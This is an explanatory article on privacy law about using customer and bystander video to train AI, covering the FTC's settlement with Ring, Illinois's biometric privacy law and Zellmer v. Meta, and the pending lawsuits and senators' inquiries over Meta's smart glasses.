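In May 2023, the FTC filed a complaint alleging that Ring had once let every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, view any customer's videos whether or not their work required it. One employee allegedly watched thousands of videos belonging to at least 81 women, from cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. The FTC also accused Ring of using customers' videos to train algorithms without properly telling them or getting their consent, and of failing to keep hackers out of customers' accounts.

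Ring denied breaking the law but agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The binding settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds and restrict human access to videos. Ring also had to delete data, models and algorithms derived from videos that the FTC considered unlawfully reviewed, which goes further than a customer can by deleting a clip.

Visitors would have benefited much less than customers from the FTC's case against Ring. Deleting a video also removes any visitors in it, but the refunds went to customers, and individuals cannot sue under the law the FTC used. The deception claim depended on what Ring had told its customers, and visitors seldom read the privacy policy for somebody else's camera. The FTC might have a better argument that secretly training AI on footage of visitors is unfair, because unfairness covers substantial harm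 that people cannot reasonably avoid. It would still have to show that the harm was substantial.

### Biometric privacy laws

Some states have stronger rules for data about people's bodies. The best known law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires a company to inform people and get their written permission before it collects a scan of their face geometry. Individuals can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

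The Illinois law does not treat an ordinary photograph as biometric data, so training a robot on the dinner video would probably not violate the law unless the company also scanned the guest's face geometry.

A 2024 federal appeals court decision, *Zellmer v. Meta*, shows a limit on bystanders' claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's software turned each face into a string of numbers and compared it with the stored faces of users who had turned on face recognition. The court accepted that the law can protect people who have no relationship with the company, but Zellmer lost because the numbers could not identify someone who was not a user.

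By the same reasoning, software that detects faces only to blur them probably does not break the Illinois law. A system that registers consenting people and hides everyone else is legally riskier for its developer, because it has to compare every face it encounters with the registered ones.

Face recognition in smart glasses would give bystanders a much stronger claim. The Hamburg authority found empty database tables for faces in Meta's app. Rijo adds that WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in June 2026 on a recognition feature that existed briefly before Meta removed it. In March, Meta was asked, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), how it would get express consent from everyone whose biometric data its glasses captured, including bystanders.

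### Where the cases against Meta stand

The class action over Meta's glasses began in a federal court in California in March 2026, after newspapers reported what labellers in Nairobi had seen. The plaintiffs allege that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors for AI development. On 31 August they added people to the case who had never bought or worn the glasses (Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). They argue that even a bystander who agrees to appear in a recording has not agreed to let Meta collect it, show it to workers overseas and exploit it.

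Adding bystanders matters because Meta cannot use its terms of service to show consent from people who never accepted them. However, bystanders may find it harder to prove that Meta holds a picture of them.

Hong reports that Meta disputes the allegations. The court has not decided whether they are true. *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) reports that more than 70 people claim in a separate suit that labellers saw their intimate images. Data protection authorities in the UK and Kenya have also been looking into the glasses, but neither appears to have published findings.

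On 29 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claiming that Meta had identified risks to bystanders before it launched its first glasses in 2021 (Yildirim, 2026, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*). They distinguished human review for a service that the person in the picture has knowingly requested from showing unsuspecting people's intimate moments to strangers for AI training. Their questions included which images Meta trains on and whether people can have data captured by the glasses deleted.

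The two senators gave Meta until 25 November to answer their letter, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026). No reply appears to have become public by early December. Meta is not obliged to answer, although a refusal could strengthen the senators' case for new legislation.

A court in Amsterdam may be the first to rule on training. On 26 November, Dutch groups including the consumer organisation Consumentenbond asked the court to halt sales of the glasses and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that the court is expected to rule by 24 December.
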